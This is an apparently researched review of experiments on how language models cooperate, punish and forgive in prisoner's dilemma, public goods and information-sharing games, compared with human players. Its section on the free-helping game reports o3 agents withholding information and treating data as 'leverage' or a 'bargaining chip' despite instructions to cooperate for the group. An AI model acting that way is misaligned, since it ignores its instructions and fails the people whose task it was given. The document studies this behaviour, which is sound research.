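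These results are now mainly of historical interest. Han and colleagues also told the models to pretend to be human, so their experiment tested how well the models could imitate people. The models may play differently without that instruction.

The 2026 network study is only partly consistent with them. On the grid, Llama 4 agents cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, as the students did. On the irregular network, the agents cooperated less with fixed neighbours, while the students again cooperated more. The human results are uncertain too. The same students played both conditions in sequence, so they may have cooperated less in the reshuffled control because they had already learned to defect. Rand and colleagues also note that the Spanish experiment ran each network only once.

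*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, another experiment from 2026, supports the 2024 result more clearly. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners but in only 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the models hardly reacted to shuffling or cooperated more. Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Shuffling removes most of the chance that a partner will return a favour or take revenge. People responded to that change in incentives, while the high cooperation of models such as Qwen looks like a default.

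### How forgiving were earlier models?

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first checked that the models understood the rules and could read the record of play, and most answers were at least 80% accurate. They then measured, among other things, how readily each model returned to cooperating after the opponent defected.

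Llama 2 mostly defected against hostile opponents but nearly always forgave defections when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. GPT-3.5 became more cooperative more gradually as opponents defected less. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the opponent never defected. None of the models had all three traits that make tit-for-tat successful: being slow to defect first, quick to retaliate and forgiving.

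Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and that Llama 3 behaved more like people. But their human benchmark came from other experiments, in which people faced partners who could react to their moves, whereas the models played a random opponent. Forgiving a random opponent doesn't make it more likely to cooperate, and defecting in every round earns the most points. Llama 2 therefore lost points by tolerating defection, and Llama 3, which cooperated less, was usually closer to the best response.

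Newer models as a group are not "nicer than humans." In Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in a game announced as a single round, while people cooperated about 10% of the time. Models also differ widely in the repeated game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates of 69% to 72% for Anthropic's models and 8% to 57% for Google's.

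Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the chance of another round, using a human experiment by Dal Bó as the benchmark. Players got 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 100 and its partner 10. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation can be worthwhile once the chance of another round reaches (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 54%. When that chance rose from 50% to 75%, human cooperation increased from 27.4% to 37.6%. The models' average cooperation rate barely changed, from 38.4% to 37.8%.

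At 75%, the models' average cooperation rate was almost identical to the human average. But DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 0.8% of the time and Claude 3.5 98.7%, and only GPT-4o, at 36.6%, was near the average. As in the network game, the models resembled people on average but not individually.

### What "more cooperative than people" means

In these experiments, a model is "more cooperative than people" if it chooses the cooperative action more often than human players do with anonymous partners. Not every model does this. The Llama 4 agents cooperated less than the students in three of the four network conditions.

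Whether a higher cooperation rate makes the group better off depends on the payoffs. In a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each cooperative move adds exactly one point to the group's total. In the Spanish network game, the total also depends on who meets whom. Suppose ten players form five pairs. If six cooperators pair up with one another and four defectors do the same, the cooperators earn 7 points each and the defectors earn nothing, for a total of 42. If five cooperators each meet a defector, the defectors earn 10 each and the cooperators earn nothing, so the group earns 50 with less cooperation.

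A high cooperation rate also does not show that a model can protect itself from exploiters, since an unconditional cooperator has the highest rate. In a test by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 came close to cooperating unconditionally. It played against an opponent that always defected, with the full history in its prompt, and learned to defect within about ten rounds. It then gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it was cooperating fully. When the researchers showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

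GPT-4 defended itself better, cutting its cooperation sharply when Han and colleagues gradually replaced its cooperating neighbours with defectors. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent switched from one fixed strategy to another mid-game. If the new strategy is to defect, a cooperative player loses points in every round before it adjusts.

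## Public goods games with a choice of sanctions

A player in the network game can respond to a defector only by defecting too, which also hurts any neighbours who cooperated. Some experiments let players pay to punish or reward a single member of their group instead. These experiments usually use a public goods game, a social dilemma in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pool.

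### How the game works

Suppose four players have 100 points each, and each one either keeps the points or puts them all into the pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, including those who gave nothing. A player then earns:

| Other players who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
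| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player always earns 50 more by keeping the points than by contributing them, because each player gets back only half of their own contribution. But the four players earn 200 each if they all contribute, compared with 100 each if they all keep their points.

In general, a player who starts with e tokens and contributes c of them earns

e − c + α × C / N,

where C is the group's total contribution, α the multiplier and N the number of players. Each contributed token returns α / N to the player who gave it and adds α − 1 to the group's total. The game is therefore a social dilemma whenever α is greater than 1 but less than N.

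In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) added a choice at the start of each round, when every player joins either a group with sanctions or one without. Each player gets 20 tokens to keep or contribute to their own group's pool, which has a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then receives another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions can use to reward or punish each other after seeing who contributed what. One token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and one spent on punishment takes three away.

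Punishment can make contributing worthwhile. If six of seven members contribute everything and the seventh gives nothing, the free-rider gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. If the other six then each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. But because punishing also costs tokens, each member would rather leave it to the others, which social scientists call a second-order dilemma. Each token spent on punishment costs the group four, one from the punisher and three from the target, whereas a reward only moves a token from one member to another.

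### What people chose

The 2006 experiment had 84 participants, who played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. In the first round only 36.9% chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the rest. By the last round 92.9% chose it. Its members then gave an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 among the few players outside it, and they also earned more. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, so a minority of enforcers was apparently enough.

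Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories reproduced all the main results. In Oxford, only 63.9% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, players who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more than the others. The initial reluctance did not replicate, as more than half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round.

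### What the agents chose

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played this game for 15 rounds, with every agent in a group running on the same model. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw anonymous records of everyone's recent actions and earnings. The prompt included the game's name and rules but no goal for the agents.

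The researchers compared four conventional models with three reasoning models from OpenAI, and they ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, an agent counts as free-riding in a round if it gave five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
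| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
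| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguished four patterns in contributions over time. Contributions rose or stayed high in groups of the four conventional models. In o1-mini groups they fell towards zero as agents left the group with sanctions. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection, but these two had only one run each, and the others had five.

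The conventional models gave more but did not always earn more. An agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. GPT-4o-mini agents gave almost 15 tokens each and earned only 41.4, less than agents using o1-preview or o3-mini at low effort. Agents using o3-mini at high effort earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Their contributions should have earned them about 47.5. Punishment must have used up the difference, because rewards leave the group's total unchanged.

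Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human benchmark of 18.3 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. However, people took time to reach that level, giving an average of about 9 tokens in the first round and about 18 in the last across both groups. Agents also lost less on each token they gave. With everyone in one group, each of the seven agents got back 0.23 tokens for every token contributed, while each of the 12 people got back only 0.13.

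To enforce cooperation, people used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o groups had no free-riding despite almost no punishment, so the threat of sanctions probably doesn't explain their cooperation. People appear to have joined the group with sanctions because they earned more there, whereas the conventional models may simply have preferred the option that sounded more cooperative.

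Further tests suggest that Llama cooperates by default. It gave about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, and whether a punishment token took away three tokens or one. The defection of o1-mini doesn't fit a purely selfish calculation either. A selfish player ignores the multiplier if it is below the group size, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 when the multiplier rose to 2.5. Each variation had only one run, so this could be chance.

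Some conventional models do respond to the multiplier. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0 all contributed more as it rose from 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.9. A player that gives some weight to the others' earnings would do the same, because a higher multiplier makes each contribution more valuable to them. Contributions started at similar levels in English and Vietnamese but collapsed faster in Vietnamese, although the payoffs were the same.

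### Turning reasoning on and off

The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* differ in their training data and training feedback as well as in reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a better test by varying only the amount of reasoning. They used the four-player game from the worked example and ran each condition 100 times. They gave the models no goal and told them that future interaction was uncertain.

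GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop had already occurred by five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. In one example, the last reasoning step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to pursue self-interest.

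Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, an open-weight Chinese model, both have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. The table also includes the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has no say.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public goods game | 99% contributed | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prisoner's dilemma | 100% cooperated | 96% |
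| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dictator game | gave 41 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3-30B, public goods game | 64% contributed | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% cooperated | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, dictator game | gave 50 points | 10 points |

Reasoning lowered giving in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning on, so reasoning does not always lead to defection. Models can also defect often without reasoning, since DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of trials without any reasoning mode.

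Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models punished. In one game, a bystander could spend 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, compared with 59% for the reasoning model o1. With reasoning, Qwen's rate fell from 100% to 59%, but Claude's rose from 97% to 100%.

Li and Shirado then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures match a group's gain over keeping its points, which can be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o responded by contributing less, and cooperation in groups with two of each fell from 57.5% in the first round to below 50%. Comparing the two models only within mixed groups would favor o1, even though each added o1 agent lowered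 the group's earnings.

The study's title comes from a human experiment that Rand, Greene and Nowak published in 2012, in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute. Psychologists still debate whether quick decisions make people more generous. Li and Shirado suggest that models may give spontaneously because developers train them on feedback from people who favour prosocial answers. They suggest that the "greed" may come from reasoning techniques that began with programs for poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation also fits the data. Contributing is a dominated action in a single round, and a model that works through the arithmetic is more likely to reach that conclusion.

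### When helping costs nothing

An agent that free-rides in a public goods game may be playing correctly if it cares only about its own points. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that justification by using a game in which agents lose nothing by helping and are all prompted to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

Ten agents running on the same model play 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times at no cost. It keeps a copy of anything it sends. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it and nothing for the agents that supplied the information.

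A purely selfish agent would neither gain directly nor lose by sending a piece, so whether it sends one should depend on the instruction. The best policy is to request everything needed, send whatever others request, and submit as soon as possible. Each task then takes two rounds, which allows about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in total. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204.

No model matched the program's 204 completed tasks. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the program requested every missing piece of information for the agents, who only had to send information and submit tasks, so a low score suggests unwillingness to help. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a low score indicates a lack of ability. The table gives tasks completed as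 a share of the program's 204.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

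Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but bad at asking, and GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both conditions. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it received every answer automatically, and very badly when it had to supply answers itself. Its private notes also suggest that it was unwilling to help. In 39.3% of them it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The game had no market, but o3 called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip" in one note.

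The agents may have bargained selfishly, holding back pieces to trade for ones they needed. That would still violate the instruction, and it didn't work. Each o3 agent completed about 3 tasks on average, out of a possible 20.

Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weak. In the normal game it answered 94.6% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. When the program took over the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, down from 95%. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. The condition with automated requests therefore tests more than willingness, and other evidence is needed to conclude from a low score that a model is unwilling. Such evidence exists for o3.

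The researchers tried three remedies:

- **A bonus.** Agents received $1,000 for every piece they sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%.
- **An explicit procedure.** The prompt spelled out the policy of requesting, sending and submitting. GPT-5-mini's output doubled, DeepSeek-R1's rose by 78% and o3's by 83%.
- **Hidden results.** Agents no longer saw one another's revenue, public notices or their own earlier notes. GPT-5-mini improved by 49% and o3 by 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 15% worse, though the last two changes are within the range of chance.

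Yadav and colleagues conclude that procedures help models that lack ability and bonuses help those that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this, but GPT-5-mini scored 95% on ability and still gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. This may be because the procedure also includes a direct order to send what others request, instead of only a general wish for cooperation. Even with the bonus, o3 groups completed less than half of the possible tasks.

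### Does capability lower cooperation?

The free-helping game does not support the claim that more capable models generally cooperate less. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between this rating and performance in the game was 0.16. With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study cannot rule out a moderate effect, positive or negative. OpenAI's o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, did much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and came first overall.

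*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models, with similar results. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its reasoning version 26.5%, a far smaller gap than Li and Shirado found for Qwen.

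Whether newer models cooperate more also varies by developer. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated least and the newer Gemini 3 Flash most. Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time, far less than its large ones. In other experiments, some recent models defect in a single round without extended reasoning, while some newer models reach better truces when they share a codebase.

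Reasoning often makes a model respond more to incentives, which lowers cooperation when defecting gives the individual a higher payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested the reverse case with a "harmony game", in which cooperating is also best for the individual. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all used as reasoning models, cooperated every time, while the older models without reasoning sometimes did not. The reasoning models also adjusted more to their partner's strategy.

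Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like a strategic player in the 25-model study's ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

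## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments and the effect of wording

A player that calculates should stop cooperating when a match is likely to end soon. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran seven tournaments in which one model did this. But in October 2026, other researchers changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points just by rewriting its persona as a bullet list. The two results are hard to reconcile if models either calculate or imitate, but not both.

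### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Most of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs and of two LLM agents. The programs included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that chose at random. A "Bayesian" program estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best response. Everyone played everyone else for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each LLM agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its total score and the chance that the match would end after each round.

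The models were small and released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played in two tournaments, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in the other five. The table shows how often the newer pair cooperated, and how many points a player could expect against a grim-trigger partner by always cooperating or always defecting. The expected points ignore the cap of 30 rounds.

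| Chance of ending after each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini nearly stopped cooperating once cooperation was no longer worthwhile. A model that had only copied tit-for-tat would have kept opening with a cooperative move. This is good evidence that Gemini responded to the incentive, but not that it calculated the expected scores. It could have followed the textbook advice to defect in a one-shot game, since a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round is close to one. A harder test would use chances of ending just above and below the 50% threshold.

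GPT-4o-mini didn't respond this way. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming more cooperative as matches got shorter, but the rise in its cooperation rate from 87% to 96% may not reflect any change in strategy. In short matches, most moves are opening moves, made before an opponent has given the model a reason to retaliate. A player that always opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates later would show the same rise. By the definition used here, GPT-4o-mini's opening move looks like a default.

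### Who survived

Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the program multiplied a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded the result to a whole number. Squaring was meant to strengthen selection, but with only two copies of each strategy, rounding cancelled most of the effect. A strategy that scored 10% above average would go from 2 copies to 2.42, which rounds back to 2.

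Survival was therefore easy in most of the tournaments. With the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases, and even the random player kept both of its copies. With a 10% chance, the Bayesian program, which is fairly simple, grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o-mini finished with three and Gemini with two.

When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. The other 8 players at the end were copies of a program that defects first and then plays tit-for-tat. All the other players, including GPT-4o-mini, were eliminated. Selection favoured the model that responded best to the incentives, but the group ended up worse off because the survivors defected against one another in almost every match, earning 1 point a round instead of the 3 they could have earned by cooperating.

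The last tournament started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player, with a 10% chance of ending. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 62.6% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Claude finished with five copies, Gemini with six and GPT-4o-mini with three, so forgiveness wasn't clearly a handicap. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more here because it realised that its opponents were not simple programs. A simpler explanation is that Gemini reciprocates and more of its partners cooperated.

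Each tournament ran only once, so a difference of one or two copies at the end could easily be due to chance, though the collapse of Gemini's cooperation is too large for that.

### What a written reason can show

The models wrote a short reason before every move, nearly 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models label a random tenth of them. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 95% of its reasons and GPT-4o-mini in 76%. Both discussed the opponent in about three quarters of theirs, but that figure depends on what counts as discussing the opponent. One labeller counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's strategy, while the other counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

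Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these reasons produced the moves. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so a reason written before the move can influence the move. They also cite mistakes in the reasons that were followed by moves that fit them. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini once calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. In the labelled sample from that tournament, this was the only reason in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. GPT-4o-mini once wrongly recalled that its opponent had always cooperated, and then cooperated itself.

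These cases fit the claim that a model's reasoning affects its choice, but they don't prove it. A model already inclined to cooperate might be more likely to write down a mistaken premise that supports cooperation. The correlations have the same weakness, since the features of the game that lead a model to discuss the horizon may also lead it to defect. An experimenter could test the claim by changing the number in Gemini's reasoning from 4 to 1.33 and seeing whether the model defects when it continues from there, but Payne and Alloui-Cros did not try this.

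A model can also mention a fact without using it. In one written reason, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate because doing so "could foster trust". The model had the information, but its conclusion doesn't follow from it.

In the prompts used in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the reply format puts the action first and a short reason second. The written reason therefore can't have caused the action, although the model may have reasoned privately beforehand.

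### Unforgiving play by GPT-4

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again after one defection, even if its partner cooperated in every later round.

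GPT-4's refusal to forgive looks like grim trigger, but it also scored higher than forgiving would have. Each player received 8 points when both cooperated, and a lone defector received 10. Against a partner that cooperates in the remaining nine rounds regardless of what GPT-4 does, GPT-4 earns 90 points by defecting and 72 by forgiving. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected from the start.

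Other tests suggest that GPT-4 was not planning ahead. It didn't change its play in the final round, when the other player could no longer retaliate, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. Telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes made it cooperate again. The 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that this happened in round 3. People also become more forgiving when they know that mistakes can happen.

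GPT-4's unforgiving play was fairly robust to changes in wording. Akata and colleagues varied the order and labels of the options, the cover story, and whether the payoffs were in points, dollars or coins. In all but two combinations of labels, order and payoff units, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds. Both exceptions used coins. Some habits therefore persist when the wording changes, so robustness to wording doesn't by itself show that a model is calculating.

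### Predicting the partner first

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game, in which the players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays 10 points to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other pays the reverse. Many pairs of people take turns between the two. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated, it kept choosing the option that paid it more, so it earned 10 points in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 5. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had alternated in step with the program.

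GPT-4 did recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching two other players. But its predictions affected its choices only when the researchers had it write down each prediction before choosing a move. It then began to alternate from round 5.

Predicting first also helped with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the version that did this scored higher in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not detectably change.

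### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* also gives players a strategic persona. Its instructions, originally written as prose, are to maximise long-term payoff, study the opponent for exploitable patterns, and adjust strategy to gain an advantage "while staying competitive". The researchers rewrote these instructions as four bullets and as a table with four labelled rows. Two copies of a model with the same persona then played ten rounds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each condition had 30 runs, paired across conditions by random seed.

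GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullet list, and its average payoff was 1.48 points a round lower with the list. The table shows the size of the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced the prose with another format. Against a copy, cooperation always fell. The figures for fixed programs average the size of the change across four opponents: tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect.

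| Model | Bullet list, against a copy | Bullet list, against programs | Table, against a copy | Table, against programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

The versions differ slightly in content. The last bullet, "Stay strategic and competitive", turns a passing phrase into a separate instruction, which a model might reasonably take more seriously. That could explain Gemini's results, because the table contains the same instruction and lowered Gemini's cooperation by the same amount. But GPT-5.2 still cooperated about 97% of the time with the table, so the instruction can't explain its results. The layout itself seems to matter for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

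Even GPT-5.2's cooperation with the prose persona is hard to explain as an attempt to maximize points. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so a player with that aim should defect in round ten. If every defection in the 98.2% condition had come in round ten, the model would still have cooperated in 82% of its moves in that round.

### Why playing a copy can magnify the effect

Switching from prose to the bullet list had a larger effect against a copy than against the fixed programs for three of the models, and a smaller one for DeepSeek. One likely reason for the larger effect is retaliation. Suppose both copies play grim trigger but occasionally defect unprovoked. If the chance of an unprovoked defection is 1% per move, the pair has an 82% chance of getting through ten rounds without one. If the format raises the chance per move to 10%, the pair's chance falls to 12%. A program that always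 cooperates never retaliates, so defecting against it can't set off a chain of retaliation.

Self-play can hide sensitivity to wording as well as magnify it. Replacing the prose with the table changed GPT-5.2's play by almost 59 points against the programs but by only about 1 against a copy of itself. A researcher who tested only self-play would have concluded that the table made no difference.

### Framing and memory

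Changing the description of the game had smaller effects. The researchers described it in standard terms, in moral terms (as a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person) or in terms of risk. Cooperation rates differed between descriptions by at most 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Claude. Gemini's difference of 9 percentage points could have been due to chance. GPT-5.2 cooperated most under the moral description. The risk description called cooperating "safer", although a cooperator can end up with 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1.

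The format in which the models saw past rounds had the smallest effect. The researchers showed the rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference was 6.2 points, for GPT-5.2, and no other model showed a statistically significant effect.

GPT-5.2 cooperated less under the standard description in the framing experiment than it did with the same prose persona in the persona experiment, a difference the researchers don't discuss. Its cooperation rose by 19.3 points from the standard description to the moral one, so it can't have been above 80.7% under the standard one, compared with 98.2% in the persona experiment. This may be because the model was told to maximise its total points in the standard description but was asked for "a reasonable action" in the persona experiment.

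### When a model knows more than it uses

A model may predict its opponent's actions well but fail to act on that prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examined this in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its simplest games, the model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent that chose at random with fixed odds. The payoffs varied between games. To find the best response, the model only had to estimate the opponent's odds and compare the average payoffs of A and B.

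The researchers estimated the models' beliefs by asking each model for the odds and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the odds from the language model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the models' own answers. The models had usable information that they didn't report correctly, which the researchers call an observation-belief gap.

The study found a second gap between belief and action. In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the probe's estimate would have captured 96.2% of the rest.

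The gap doesn't depend on the probe, because the models also did worse than the best response to the odds they stated themselves. The probe's estimate may not reflect the model's belief, since a similar statistical model trained only on the game record estimated the opponent's odds almost as well. Estimating those odds mostly requires counting past moves.

Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. When the best action was labelled A, the models often gave it a probability above 90%. When it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference was for the letter, not its place in the list. An experimenter who always labels cooperation A would overstate how cooperative such a model is.

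Shifting the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent moved their play in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt affected their choices more strongly but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Predicting first helped GPT-4 in the coordination game, but it isn't a general solution.

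These models had to reply with only a letter, so they couldn't work through the payoffs in writing. They are also weaker than current models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. In a collective-risk game, models also gave correct answers that didn't change how they played.

### Disguising a familiar game

If models play from memory, they should do worse at a familiar game in an unfamiliar form. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this with tic-tac-toe. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game as tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to each number, so the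 winning total is 30. Another version turns the numbers into jumps across a river.

Six small and mid-sized models each played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. On the version with 5 added, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and that of gpt-oss 120B from 90.1% to 77.9%. But GPT-5 mini improved from 92.2% to 97.1%, Qwen 3.5 from 94.9% to 98.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 95.6% to 99.1%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.5% on both versions. No disguise consistently made the models play worse, so they were not relying only on memorised board positions.

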